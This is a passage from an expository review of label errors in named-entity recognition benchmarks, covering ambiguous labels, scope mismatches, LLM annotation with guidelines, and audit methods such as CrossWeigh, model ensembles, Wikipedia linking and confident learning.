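A split vote does not prove that a text is ambiguous. Five students took William Hill for a person, but the text is clear to anyone who knows the betting company, and the PER label is still an error. In the Australia sentence, nine of the 14 chose ORG, although the original rules label national teams as locations. People who have just gone through the guidelines can also miss the less intuitive rules.

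"God" is different, because no knowledge of the world tells an annotator whether a deity belongs with persons or with everything else. Either answer is defensible until somebody writes a rule. The true spread of opinion on such names may be wider than the table suggests, since Peng and colleagues dropped the 13 students who strayed furthest from the published labels. (Some of those may simply have been careless.)

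Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers too often treat label variation as noise. They assume a single true answer and try to minimise disagreement, even though some disagreement arises because several answers are plausible. Strict F1 has the same assumption built in. If a model labels "God" as PER, it gets a match on the original labels but a false positive and a false negative on CleanCoNLL. The 1995 MUC rulebook's option to list two acceptable types would have solved this.

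If 9.5% of the differences are ambiguous, about 50 test labels are affected, and a model that chose the other reading every time would lose just under one point of F1. That loss is small, but on the original labels it is larger than the gap between the best two models that Rueda and colleagues tested, which was about half a point.

### Entities outside a benchmark's scope

The effects are much larger when a model looks for a wider range of things than the annotators did. The detector in *ToMMeR* is an extreme example because it has no list of types. It is a small add-on, with about 274,000 parameters, that uses a language model's internal states to score every stretch of up to 25 tokens for whether it is a mention. Its training data came from GPT-3.5 and covered a very broad range of types, and *ToMMeR* counts general concepts such as "philosopher" and "oxidation process" as mentions.

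Across 13 benchmarks, the detector found 92.6% of the gold mentions, but its precision was only 23.2%. On the English part of MultiNERD, a corpus in ten languages that software labelled with 15 entity types, recall was 98.6% and precision 21.7%. The English part has about 238,000 labelled mentions, so the detector marked roughly 850,000 spans that have no label. These can't plausibly all be omissions, because more than three entities would then be missing for each labelled one.

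The developers made a second estimate of precision by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judge detected spans and having people independently judge a sample of them. Using Wikipedia's definition of an entity, the model accepted 92.8% of the spans from MultiNERD and 92.3% of those from GENIA. Because a model may accept too many spans, the developers corrected these rates with prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the amount by which the model's acceptance rate exceeded the human rate on the spans both had judged. This lowered the estimate by 2.0 points for MultiNERD, to 90.8% (lower confidence limit 89.4%), and by 5.2 points for GENIA, to 87.1% (lower confidence limit 84.0%).

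The raw agreement of 91.5% between the judge and the human raters on MultiNERD overstates how well they agreed, because two raters who each accept more than nine spans in ten would agree about 85% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.45 for MultiNERD and only 0.24 for GENIA. The calibrated estimates depend on the human raters being right, though not on the judge being right about each span. The raters were computer scientists, all of them authors or colleagues, and not specialists in biology.

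The 21.7% is the share of detected spans that have a label in MultiNERD, and the 90.8% is the share that are entities in the broad sense of an encyclopaedia. Most of the gap consists of real entities outside the benchmark's scope, as the developers concluded.

The other benchmarks support this interpretation. Precision was lowest (12.7%) on a corpus where annotators marked only diseases, so every gene, hospital or person the detector found counted as an error. Names inside other names explain a smaller part of the gap. When the developers forced the detector to output only non-overlapping spans, as in MultiNERD, precision rose from 21.7% to 30.0%.

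Scope can also differ in ways that a list of types does not show. SPY is a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations whose creators labeled personal information only if it belonged to the person asking. If a tenant asks about a landlord, only the tenant's name is labeled. De Bourcy and colleagues tested the released version of Privacy Filter on SPY, then tested it again after further training on part of SPY's training data.

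| Share of SPY training data used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.983 |

Without further training, more than half of the tokens that the model marked had no matching label. The researchers attribute the low precision to the rule about the author, and the lower recall to unusual types of account numbers in SPY. The rule about the author matters far more. Training on 10% of the data would have raised F1 to 0.87 if it had improved only precision, but F1 would have stayed at 0.58 if it had improved only recall.

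Privacy Filter needed very few examples to improve, which suggests that it could already find names and had to learn whose names to mark. SPY's training and test texts are both synthetic and probably share phrasing, and learning that phrasing may account for part of the gain. Further training was needed because users have no other way to give Privacy Filter a new definition of private information.

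SPY also shows a risk in OpenAI's review of PII-Masking-300k, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether each unlabelled string was personal information. The landlord's name is personal information, so the same review of SPY would probably have reported as missing a great many labels that the dataset's makers had left out on purpose.

### Models that have the guidelines

A language model, unlike Privacy Filter, can take the guidelines as part of its prompt. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, measured how much this helps. They tested three models on 100 documents from each of three biomedical corpora, using two prompts. One contained only a short instruction, the entity types and the output format, and the other added the guidelines written for the human annotators. The table gives strict F1 without and with the guidelines.

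| Corpus | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.55 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| BioRED (several biomedical types) | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.53 |

The same models scored higher on the same texts once they had the guidelines, so part of their earlier "error" came from not knowing the benchmark's conventions. Kim and colleagues also attribute the low scores mainly to a mismatch with those conventions rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The gains were by far the largest on NCBI Disease, which fits this explanation. Any model knows roughly what a chemical is, but NCBI Disease divides disease names into four classes, including one for diseases that modify another noun, and nobody could guess the boundaries between them without the guidelines.

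Guidelines did not close the gap, however. The strongest evidence that models fall short comes from *Universal NER v2* (2026), in which Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues extended a collection of corpora in 22 languages that uses much simpler types, only person, location and organisation. They gave three language models the annotators' guidelines and compared the output with the labels of the person who had annotated the most documents in each corpus. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.497, followed by GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Two people labelling the same text averaged 0.741.

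On most of the parallel test sets, the GPT and Gemini models marked 30% to 90% more entities than people did. In English, people marked 682 and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262. Even if GPT-5 Mini had found all 682, its F1 could not have exceeded 0.70. Blevins and colleagues think that many of the extra answers were generic references, for example to an organisation without its name. They did not check each answer, so some could be entities the annotators missed. But to explain the whole difference in English, the annotators would have had to miss almost as many entities as they marked.

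The models also failed to follow explicit rules, such as one that classifies geopolitical entities as organisations and another that separates nationalities from locations. They sometimes marked too few entities rather than too many. On Hebrew and Korean, all three marked 30% to 60% fewer than human annotators did, and differences over scope in the English guidelines do not easily explain this.

There are reasons not to read too much into the 0.497. Blevins and colleagues chose the models partly for their price and did not try to improve the prompt. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones are now available. Human annotators did not always agree either. In the Korean test set, the F1 between two annotators was 0.945 for persons but only 0.443 for organisations. Blevins and colleagues attribute the low agreement to names like the White House, which can mean an organisation that announces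 a policy or a place that hosts a meeting, in contexts too thin to show which is meant.

Further training does not remove the problem completely. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the full CoNLL-2003 training set, which gave it thousands of examples of the conventions. They then compared its errors with those of an older tagger, BERT-MRC, whose F1 was 0.8 points lower.

| Type of error (share of all errors) | BERT-MRC | Llama 3.1 |
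|---|---|---|
| Missed a gold mention | 45.5% | 13.7% |
| Right span, wrong type | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Marked text with no gold label | 11.1% | 25.2% |

Zhan and colleagues attribute the type errors to a conflict between what the model learned in pretraining and the dataset's guidelines, as with "Permian". But when they replaced the type labels with the letters A to D and retrained all eight of their models, average F1 moved by less than 0.2 points. If what the models had already learned about the word "location" were causing many errors, hiding the word should have helped. So any conflict is more likely to be about particular entity names than about the type labels.

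Their breakdown also treats every gold label as correct. They give "Super 12" as an example of marking too much. Llama labelled it MISC in a sentence about a player's contract with New South Wales. The Super 12 was a rugby competition, and CoNLL-2003 puts named events such as the 1000 Lakes Rally in MISC, so the model seems to be right and the annotators seem to have missed an entity. Rücker and Akbik traced 47% of another model's errors on this corpus to the labels, so a good part of the 25.2% may also be label errors.

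### Using disagreement to test the guidelines

If models and annotators disagree because the guidelines are incomplete, their disagreements can show where to improve the guidelines. Kim and colleagues automated this, imitating the pilot stage of an annotation project. A model labels ten documents using the current guidelines, and a program compares its labels with the gold labels and picks the most frequent kind of discrepancy. The model then explains the pattern, turns the explanation into one general rule with its exceptions, and adds the rule to the guidelines. The cycle repeats until the score on the ten documents stops rising.

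In one run, GPT-5 missed seven mentions of general disease classes, typically in lists of symptoms. The new rule required annotators to mark each condition in a list such as the symptoms of a syndrome. Misses fell to one, but the rule also produced new false positives. On the 100 separate documents, refinement typically added 0.01 to 0.03 to F1, far less than the 0.23 to 0.27 that the original guidelines had added on NCBI Disease. The gains were statistically significant on all three corpora for Gemini but on none for DeepSeek.

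This procedure treats the gold labels as correct. If annotators had often mislabelled a certain kind of name, the model would write a rule that reproduces the mistake, and F1 would go up.

Tai and Li (2026) add the missing step in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, where they audit codebooks, the social-science term for annotation guidelines, for political texts that each get one label. After finding the classes that a model most often confuses, a researcher reads five to ten of the disputed documents for each pattern alongside the relevant rules and decides on the cause.

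| What the researcher finds | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule clearly supports the label | Model error | Improve the model or the prompt |
| The rule clearly supports the model, or similar texts have different labels | Faulty labels | Re-examine the labels |
| The rule is vague or contradicts itself, and rewording would settle the matter | Faulty guidelines | Reword the rule |
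| Only a new rule could settle the matter | Undecided definition | Leave it to experts in the subject |

The same test would work for names. "East Coast" would count as a model error and "Tasmania" as a faulty label, while "God" would probably need a new rule.

One of Tai and Li's two codebooks sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. The model, Llama 3.3, did worst on "other", which the codebook defined mainly as whatever fits no other type. It also had trouble with "assassination", because a clarification in the codebook counted any body with bullet wounds, even if nobody had targeted the victim. Tai and Li reworded both entries. On 1,045 documents they had not used to diagnose the problems, F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. The average F1 over all types barely changed, as expected after a change to only two entries.

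They did not reword the rule for a third weak class. Reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses were sometimes labeled as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on combatants. No rewording could have matched both, so they recorded the inconsistency as a problem with the labels.

Much of a convention can stay unwritten, as with the second codebook, for statements about European summits. Its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and discussion (like kappa, alpha is 0 at chance level). Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. A model that works from the same text is in the same position as the independent coders, and some of its apparent errors are ones any newcomer would make.

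A rewording that helps one model may not help another. The changes that Tai and Li developed with Llama for the Pakistan codebook also helped Google's Gemma. But when they reworded an entry in the summit codebook to suit Gemma, Llama's average F1 fell by 0.035. They also warn that a higher F1 on new documents shows only that the model now reproduces the reference labels more closely. Testing whether the rules themselves had improved would require people to apply the old and new versions independently, which Tai and Li did not do.

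## How audits flag suspect labels

Two people read each of the 3,453 test sentences in CoNLL-2003 to produce CoNLL++, but the whole corpus has more than 20,000 sentences. Most audits take less work because a program picks out labels that look suspect and people recheck only those. Any wrong label the program misses stays in the benchmark.

### The same name with different labels

One early procedure looks for the same words with different labels. Dickinson and Meurers developed it in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation* for a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles in which every word has a grammatical tag. One sentence about the newspaper's centennial year appears 14 times, and "centennial" is tagged as a noun in ten copies and an adjective in four, so at least four of those tags must be wrong.

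Their program first lists every word that has more than one tag somewhere in the corpus. It then adds a neighbouring word on either side and keeps the longer string only if that string occurs again with different tags. It repeats this step until no longer string qualifies. They call these strings variation n-grams, where an n-gram is a string of n words. The longest had 224 words, and its two copies had different tags on ten of them.

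The same word can correctly have different tags in different sentences, as when "can" is a verb in one and a noun in another. Dickinson and Meurers therefore treated a tag difference as stronger evidence of an error when it occurred in a longer repeated string, and as weaker evidence when it fell at the edge of the string. For example, "joined" had two different tags at the start of a 37-word string, and both were correct because "has" came before it in only one copy.

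Of the 2,495 tagging differences checked in strings of six words or more, 2,436 (98%) were errors. Of the 59 genuine ambiguities, 57 were at the edge of a string. In 140 of the errors, the tags clearly should have matched, but the tagging manual did not settle which was right. For example, "Brothers" in "Salomon Brothers" was tagged as a singular name 42 times and as a plural one 30 times.

Reviewers waste almost no time with this method, but it finds errors only in text that repeats. Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) call this the method's main weakness in *Annotation Error Detection*. In one of their examples from CoNLL-2003, "Wimbledon" is labelled as a location in "toppling Wimbledon champion Richard Krajicek" and as MISC in the headline of the same article, "topples Wimbledon champ". The neighbouring words differ, so a search for identical contexts misses the inconsistency. A search for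 the name alone would find it, but would also return every correct mention of Wimbledon as a place.

Fu and colleagues accepted that trade-off for ReCoNLL. They ignored context and compared each name's test labels with its training labels, using a measure they call the entity coverage ratio. For a single test label, the ratio is the share of the name's training mentions that have the same type. If "Chelsea" is a person six times in the training set and an organisation four times, a PER label in the test set scores 0.6 and an ORG label 0.4. For a name with several test labels, the ratio is the average. With three PER labels and two ORG labels,

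ratio = (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2) / 5 = 0.52

(The paper prints 3 as the divisor, but its answer of 0.52 is right.)

Fu and colleagues treated a label as suspect if its ratio was 0.5 or less and the name occurred in the training set. A low ratio can mean that the test label is wrong, that the training labels are wrong, or that the name has two uses, like Chelsea, which is both a football club and a first name. One of their models had an F1 of 93.4 on names missing from the training set, but only 73.6 on names that appeared there only under other types. Such labels are either wrong or unusually difficult, and people have to read them to find out which.

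The ratio gives no information about names that never occur in the training set. It also misses many boundary errors, because "Arthur Yates and Co" and "Arthur Yates and Co ltd" count as different names. It cannot find unlabelled entities either, because it is calculated from the existing labels.

### Searching for names that have no label

A list of known names can fill that gap. Ehsan and Solorio (2026), in *A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages*, used one on three corpora in languages of Pakistan. For a first estimate, they took the names that annotators had marked in the Urdu corpus and labelled every unmarked occurrence of those names in all three training sets.

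| Corpus | Original mentions | After the search | Added per 100 original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MK-PUCIT (Urdu) | 35,631 | 44,510 | 25 |
| Shahmukhi (Western Punjabi) | 6,987 | 7,536 | 8 |
| SiNER (Sindhi) | 28,198 | 31,540 | 12 |

(The paper's own percentages are lower because they are shares of the new total.)

These additions are only candidate omissions. The program ignored context, so a word that is a name in one sentence and an ordinary word in another got a label in both. The languages have no capital letters to help tell the two apart. In the Sindhi corpus, the number of organisations rose from 1,342 to 3,380. The annotators may have missed that many, or they may have used a narrower definition of an organisation than the Urdu annotators did.

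To correct the labels, Ehsan and Solorio built name lists from each corpus, keeping names that occurred at least three times. They then trained a model on the labels to find more names, kept only its most confident predictions, and used a second model to choose among them. People reviewed the validation and test sets but not the training labels, so the search took very little human time, but nobody caught the mistakes it added to the training labels. The procedure mainly adds missing labels and does little about names labeled with the wrong type.

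### Testing whether two portions follow the same rules

A benchmark's training and test sets may follow different rules if different people labelled them or the same people changed their habits. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Validating Label Consistency in NER Data Annotation*, devised a test for this and applied it to SciERC, a corpus about AI research with entity types such as Task and Method.

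If both sets follow the same labeling rules, a model trained on either should do about equally well on new sentences. Zeng and colleagues held out 550 training sentences as a new test set, then trained the same model on other data in three different orders.

| Data the model trained on, in order | Result on the 550 sentences |
|---|---|
| Two batches from the training set | Best of the three |
| A training batch, then the original test set | Stopped improving once the test set began |
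| The original test set, then a training batch | Worst in the early stages |

The test set was therefore less useful for predicting the training labels than the training set itself. The researchers saw no such gap in two other corpora, WikiGold and WNUT16.

A gap of this kind can also come from differences between the texts. The CoNLL-2003 test stories are from December and the training stories from August. When Reiss and colleagues replaced the official split with random ones, their models' F1 rose by about five points, which they attributed to the dates. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the texts, Zeng and colleagues corrected the SciERC test labels and repeated the experiment on the same sentences. The corrected sentences were about as useful for training as sentences from the training set, so the labels caused at least a large part of the gap.

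Their abstract says that the method identified inconsistency in SciERC and CoNLL-2003, "with 26.7% and 5.4% label mistakes". The 5.4% is the CoNLL++ count, and the 26.7% comes from an ordinary review of one model's apparent errors on SciERC, so neither comes from the training experiment. In that review, five annotators checked the places where the model's output differed from the gold labels, and counted a mistake only if all five reported it. They found mistakes in 147 of the 551 test sentences (26.7%). For example, "traveling salesman problem" was labelled as a Method instead of a Task.

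The 26.7% is a share of sentences, so it isn't comparable with the 7.0% of labels that CleanCoNLL changed. It could be too low, because the annotators didn't check sentences where the model agreed with the labels. But the model's F1 was only about 65, so it probably disagreed with the labels in most sentences, and the annotators would have reviewed much of the test set.

The training experiment needs no human review. It can show that one portion of a corpus has a problem, but not which labels reviewers should check. If annotators made the same mistakes throughout, models trained on either portion would predict the other's labels equally well, and the experiment would not reveal the errors.

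### Cross-checking with names held out

Audits can also find suspect labels by having a model label the corpus and then rechecking every label that differs from the model's. Dickinson and Meurers cite an early trial on part of the British National Corpus in which 13.6% of the disagreements between a tagger and the corpus were errors in the corpus.

A model can memorise the labels it is supposed to check. Auditors can avoid some of this with cross-validation, training the model on nine-tenths of the sentences and having it label the last tenth. For names this isn't enough, because the same names occur throughout the corpus. Wang and colleagues use the sentence "Chicago won game 1 with Derrick Rose scoring 25 points", where Chicago is a basketball team and should be ORG. Suppose the annotators labelled it LOC, here and in similar sentences. A model trained on the similar sentences would repeat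 the mistake, so the audit wouldn't flag it. A model trained without any labelled "Chicago" would have to rely on the surrounding words, and "won game 1" suggests a team.

Their procedure, CrossWeigh, therefore removes the names as well as the sentences:

1. Split the sentences at random into ten parts.
2. Take one part and list every name that has a label in it, whatever the type.
3. From the other nine parts, remove every sentence in which any of those names has a label, and train a tagger on the rest.
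4. Run the tagger on the part set aside, and mark each sentence where its output differs from the gold labels.
5. Do the same for the other nine parts, then repeat everything with two new random splits.

Each sentence receives between 0 and 3 marks. Wang and colleagues used these marks to train a better tagger, multiplying a sentence's weight by 0.7 for each mark. They chose 0.7 after reading 100 marked sentences and finding a real mistake in 27 of them.

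The CrossWeigh paper also tests whether the third step, holding out names, matters. The Flair tagger scored 92.87 on the original test set with ordinary training and 93.19 with CrossWeigh. With the names left in, it scored 92.88, almost no gain over ordinary training. Removing the same number of sentences at random gave 93.01. The differences are small, but they support holding out names rather than just shrinking the training data.

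Holding out names leaves less training data and takes more computation. The training and development sets have 17,291 sentences together, but only about 9,000 were left to train each tagger. With two parts instead of ten, about 5,000 were left, and the final tagger was worse than one trained in the ordinary way. Using ten parts and three splits also requires training 30 taggers. Klie and colleagues left CrossWeigh out of their comparison of detectors because it takes much more computation than plain cross-validation and is otherwise very similar.

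For an audit, the number of errors marked matters more. Wang and colleagues had already corrected the test set by hand, so they could run the procedure on the training and test data together and count how many of the test set's errors it marked.

| Tagger | Test sentences flagged | Known errors among them (of 186) | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 573 | 144 | 25% |
| VanillaNER | 822 | 146 | 18% |

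With Flair, reviewers would read a sixth of the test set and find about three-quarters of the known errors. With VanillaNER, the weaker tagger, they would read 250 more sentences and find two more errors. The share of useful flags may be higher than the table shows, because Wang and colleagues counted as errors only what they had corrected. CleanCoNLL later changed far more test sentences than Wang and colleagues did, so some of the 429 "false" flags could be labels that other auditors would change.

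CrossWeigh can flag any error that makes a label differ from the tagger's output. In the training sentence "Hapoel Haifa 3 Maccabi Tel Aviv 1", annotators had labelled only "Tel Aviv" in the second club's name, and CrossWeigh flagged the sentence in all three splits. But it can't find mistakes that follow a pattern. Home teams in fixtures such as "MINNESOTA AT MILWAUKEE" are wrongly labelled as locations, so a tagger that has never seen Milwaukee in training still learns to label the name after "AT" as a location, and its output matches the wrong label.

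Step 3 also leaves a smaller gap. It holds out only labeled names, so sentences where the annotators skipped a name remain in the training data. If they skipped it nearly everywhere, the tagger would learn to skip it too.

*Extracting Problem and Method Sentence from Scientific Papers* (2026), which classifies whole sentences, still uses CrossWeigh's approach. Models predict every label in ten rounds, and the conflicts go to an expert.

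### Ensembles of weak models

*Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus* began as a search for names that were too hard for the systems of 2003 but not for modern ones. Reiss and colleagues collected the mentions that none of the 16 original entries had found, and about a third of the gold labels they read were wrong. They then looked at mentions that all 16 entries had found but the corpus lacked, and the corpus was wrong about a third of the time there too.

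Reiss and colleagues treated a label as suspect if many models agreed with one another and contradicted it. The entries covered only the development and test sets, so they also trained models of their own. They took the numerical representation that BERT gives each token, made 16 smaller versions of it by random projection, and trained a simple classifier on each version and on the full one. They then repeated this in a ten-fold cross-validation over the whole corpus, which produced a third group of 170 models. BERT had to process the text only once, so all the training took a few hours on an old laptop.

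Reiss and colleagues kept their models weak on purpose, with F1 scores similar to those of the 2003 entries, because a model that matches the labels closely will also match the wrong ones. In CrossWeigh, by contrast, the stronger tagger gave fewer false alarms and caught almost as many errors. Strength was probably a greater risk for Reiss and colleagues because their models trained on the same names they were checking, so a strong model would have repeated the annotators' mistakes. CrossWeigh's taggers don't train on the names they check, so a stronger one is less likely to do this. Reiss and colleagues also limited false alarms by reviewing a label only if fewer than seven models in a group agreed with it.

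Each group of models produced a list of gold labels that the models rejected and a list of mentions that they found but that had no label in the corpus, which lets the method find missing labels. Reviewers also read the surrounding text and found errors that the models had not flagged. The table shows each kind of error as a percentage of all the errors found by the same search.

| Kind of error | 2003 entries | BERT models | BERT models, ten-fold | Reading nearby text |
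|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 45.7 | 49.7 | 44.7 | 67.7 |
| Wrong boundaries | 13.2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Wrong type and boundaries | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Unlabelled entity | 17.4 | 7.7 | 12.8 | 5.3 |
| Spurious label | 10.6 | 9.7 | 13.8 | 19.5 |
| Bad token or sentence break | 10.6 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 3.4 |

The BERT models exposed more bad sentence breaks because their output could run past the end of a sentence, which the file format of the 2003 entries does not allow. Reiss and colleagues could have cut the output at each sentence end, but this would have hidden the errors while raising the models' F1.

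Reading the text near flagged labels turned up more than a third of all the errors. An audit that checked only the flagged labels would have missed these. Two-thirds of them were wrong entity types, possibly because annotators tend to repeat a type error within a story or table and the models had learned some of the repetitions.

The 2003 entries and the BERT models also flagged quite different errors. After review, only 25% of the errors that either group had flagged in the development and test sets had been flagged by both. Two groups of models with different designs therefore catch more errors than one large group of similar models would.

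The reviewers read nearly four flagged labels for every one that was wrong. Each of the two reviewers read six lists, two for each of three groups of models, making 12 passes in total. Muthuraman and colleagues, from the same team, later named reducing the number of passes as one of their goals. Other detectors rank labels by the probability a single model assigns to them, which gives reviewers one list instead of six.

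### Types from Wikipedia links

The procedures above check labels against other labels in the corpus or against models trained on them. For CleanCoNLL, Rücker and Akbik added outside information from the AIDA dataset, in which a separate group of experts had already linked names in the same Reuters texts to Wikipedia pages. A correct link identifies what the name refers to, which usually determines its type.

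The original label makes "CHINA" a person in the headline about China's surprise defeat. AIDA links the word to the Wikipedia page of the national football team. Wikidata, a database that classifies the subjects of Wikipedia pages, lists the team as a national association football team, which is a kind of national sports team. Rücker and Akbik's rules count sports teams, businesses and political parties as organisations, countries, cities and islands as locations, and humans as persons, so "CHINA" becomes ORG.

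These rules determined the type of 4,163 of the 5,595 pages. For the other 1,432, no rule applied or several did, so two experts assigned the types by hand, agreeing on 94.9%. Rücker and Akbik then changed every label to match the type of its page. This took very little work, since judging 1,432 pages helped to check about 27,600 mentions.

Links are good at finding wrong types, including errors that annotators made consistently, which CrossWeigh tends to miss. But they did not help with the 7,369 mentions (21.1%) that had no link in AIDA. Some of these names were too obscure for a Wikipedia page, and others, such as "EU", lacked a link for no clear reason. Links also can't repair boundaries, and they are sometimes wrong. For example, in a story about the England football manager, AIDA linked "England" to the country. The rules are also open to dispute, as with the ORG label for national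 teams.

Rücker and Akbik looked for the remaining errors in three rounds of cross-checking based on CrossWeigh. They divided the names, rather than the sentences, into 20 batches of about 500. For each batch, they trained a model on the sentences that contained none of its names and had it label the rest. Sentences in the corpus have fewer than two mentions on average, so each model could train on about nine-tenths of them, compared with roughly half in CrossWeigh. After each round, they corrected the labels and trained the next models on the corrected data.

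| Round | The model's task | Flagged for review | Changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find names and give their types | 1,020 labels | 521 | 51% |
| 2 | Give types to names already marked | 709 labels | 98 | 14% |
| 3 | Find where names start and end | 726 sentences | 450 | 62% |

The second round was the least productive, probably because the links and the first round had already removed most of the type errors. Reiss and colleagues would have stopped before that point, since they stopped checking a list when fewer than one flag in five was an error. The third round found far more, although its figures count sentences and the others count labels. The links had not changed boundaries, and a model that detected only boundaries evidently found many cases that the first round had missed.

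The share of flagged labels that reviewers change depends on the reviewers as well as the program. The 51% in the first round therefore doesn't necessarily mean that this version of cross-checking is twice as accurate as CrossWeigh, where 25% of flags were errors. Wang and colleagues kept labels that were odd but consistent, whereas Rücker and Akbik had adopted new rules and wanted the whole corpus to follow them.

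Their reviewers could also see where each suggestion came from, because the screen showed the current label, the model's prediction, the Wikipedia page and the type derived from it. Rücker and Akbik showed all of this so that reviewers could spot inconsistencies and mark kinds of error to correct throughout the corpus, such as the time zones. They were the only two reviewers, and they acknowledge that this may have led them to change labels in doubtful cases.

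Auditors could run the whole procedure on few other corpora, because it needs a second set of annotations that links the names in the same text to Wikipedia. Ehsan and Solorio point out that smaller languages often lack both the Wikipedia coverage and the expert annotators. The three rounds of cross-checking don't need these links, so auditors could run them on any labelled corpus large enough to train a model.

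## Controlled tests of error detectors

Researchers test error detectors on data whose errors they already know, so they can count both the errors a detector finds and the ones it misses. In an audit of a real benchmark, reviewers can count only the errors the detector found.

### How to score a detector

Researchers get data with known label errors in three ways. They can take clean labels and change some at random, usually about 5%. They can take the labels of individual annotators from a project where experts later decided the correct labels. Or they can compare a corpus with its corrected version and treat every label that changed as an error. Klie and colleagues used all three when they reimplemented 18 detectors and ran them on nine English datasets.

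They divide detectors into flaggers, which mark each label as suspect or not, and scorers, which give each label a number. A flagger's marks have a precision, a recall and an F1, like a model's output. A scorer produces a ranked list, and a good one puts most of the errors near the top. The usual measure is average precision. Going down the list, the evaluator stops at each error, notes what share of the items so far are errors, and averages those shares. If a list has two errors, in first and fourth place, then

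average precision = (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75

A random ordering of a long list scores about the same as the share of errors in the data, so 0.4 is a good score if 5% of the labels are wrong.

### Confident learning on four tokens

The simplest suspicion score is self-confidence, the probability that a model gives to the annotators' label. The model must not have trained on the text it is checking, or it may repeat the label.

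*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) sets a separate threshold for each class, because a model may be more confident about some classes than others. The threshold for ORG is the average probability of ORG that the model gives to tokens labelled ORG. If a token has a different label but its probability of ORG reaches this threshold, the method counts it as a probable organisation. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method chooses the most probable one.

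The table applies this to "UK bookmakers William Hill", where annotators labelled the company as a person. The probabilities and thresholds are invented.

| Token | Annotators' label | Self-confidence | Model's most likely class | Threshold for that class | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | LOC | 0.93 | LOC (0.93) | 0.85 | No |
| bookmakers | O | 0.99 | O (0.99) | 0.99 | No |
| William | PER | 0.25 | ORG (0.72) | 0.70 | Yes |
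| Hill | PER | 0.30 | ORG (0.66) | 0.70 | No |

The model predicts ORG for both words in the name "William Hill", but the method flags only "William". It doesn't flag "Hill" because the probability of ORG is lower than the model usually gives to organisations.

Counting the flagged tokens for each pair of classes also gives an estimate of how many PER labels should be ORG, and likewise for other pairs. Northcutt and colleagues used this method to choose which ImageNet photographs crowd workers would check.

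The 2019 paper proves that, under certain conditions, the method finds every error exactly. The proof assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. For example, people are more likely to label a leopard "jaguar" than "bathtub". Annotators' mistakes with names also depend on the text, so the proof does not cover them.

### Ranking whole sentences

A reviewer has to read the whole sentence to judge one token, so Wang and Mueller (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data*, looked for the best way to rank sentences. They compared three scores for a token. The first was self-confidence. The second was self-confidence minus the probability of the model's most probable class, which is −0.47 for "William". The third was self-confidence divided by entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes.

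They then tried 11 ways to turn token scores into a sentence score. In the example, the average self-confidence is 0.62 and the lowest is 0.25. If the sentence had 16 more tokens, each scoring 0.99, the average would rise to 0.92 and nearly hide the error, but the lowest score would still be 0.25.

The test used the CoNLL-2003 test set and treated the CoNLL++ labels as correct. Two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, supplied the probabilities after training only on the training set. The table gives average precision for five of the sentence scores. Ranking the sentences at random would give about 0.05.

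| Sentence score | BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest self-confidence of any token | 0.436 | 0.402 |
| Tokens flagged by confident learning, ties broken by lowest self-confidence | 0.380 | 0.376 |
| Tokens where model and label differ | 0.342 | 0.341 |
| Tokens flagged by confident learning | 0.309 | 0.319 |
| Average self-confidence | 0.302 | 0.335 |

The lowest self-confidence performed best with both models. Several of the other methods had an adjustable setting, and Wang and Mueller gave each one the value that worked best on the same test data, so the comparison did not favour the lowest self-confidence.

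With BERT, 184 sentences contained an error. The published figures imply that a reviewer who read the 184 most suspicious sentences would find about 89 of the sentences with errors. If the sentences were instead ranked by the number of differences between the model's predictions and the labels, the idea behind CrossWeigh and the ensembles, the reviewer would find about 71. But CrossWeigh and the ensembles use many models, and this test used one at a time. Wang and Mueller also tried holding out names, as CrossWeigh does, and saw no benefit.

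The same ranking looks much better by another popular measure, the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen clean item, and here it was 0.91. But this means that, on average, 9% of the clean sentences, about 300, ranked above each faulty one. Klie and colleagues advise against this measure because errors are rare, so even a small share of the clean items can outnumber them.

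Confident learning's thresholds added almost nothing to ranking by self-confidence. When Wang and Mueller added a penalty for flagged tokens to the lowest self-confidence score, average precision changed by less than 0.01. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, got a similar result on grammatical tags in tweets. They ranked tokens by the model's loss, which gives the same order as self-confidence, and adding confident learning brought little or no improvement. The choice of model mattered far more. Across a broad range of language models and settings, models that fitted the task better also found errors more precisely.

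### Watching a model learn the labels

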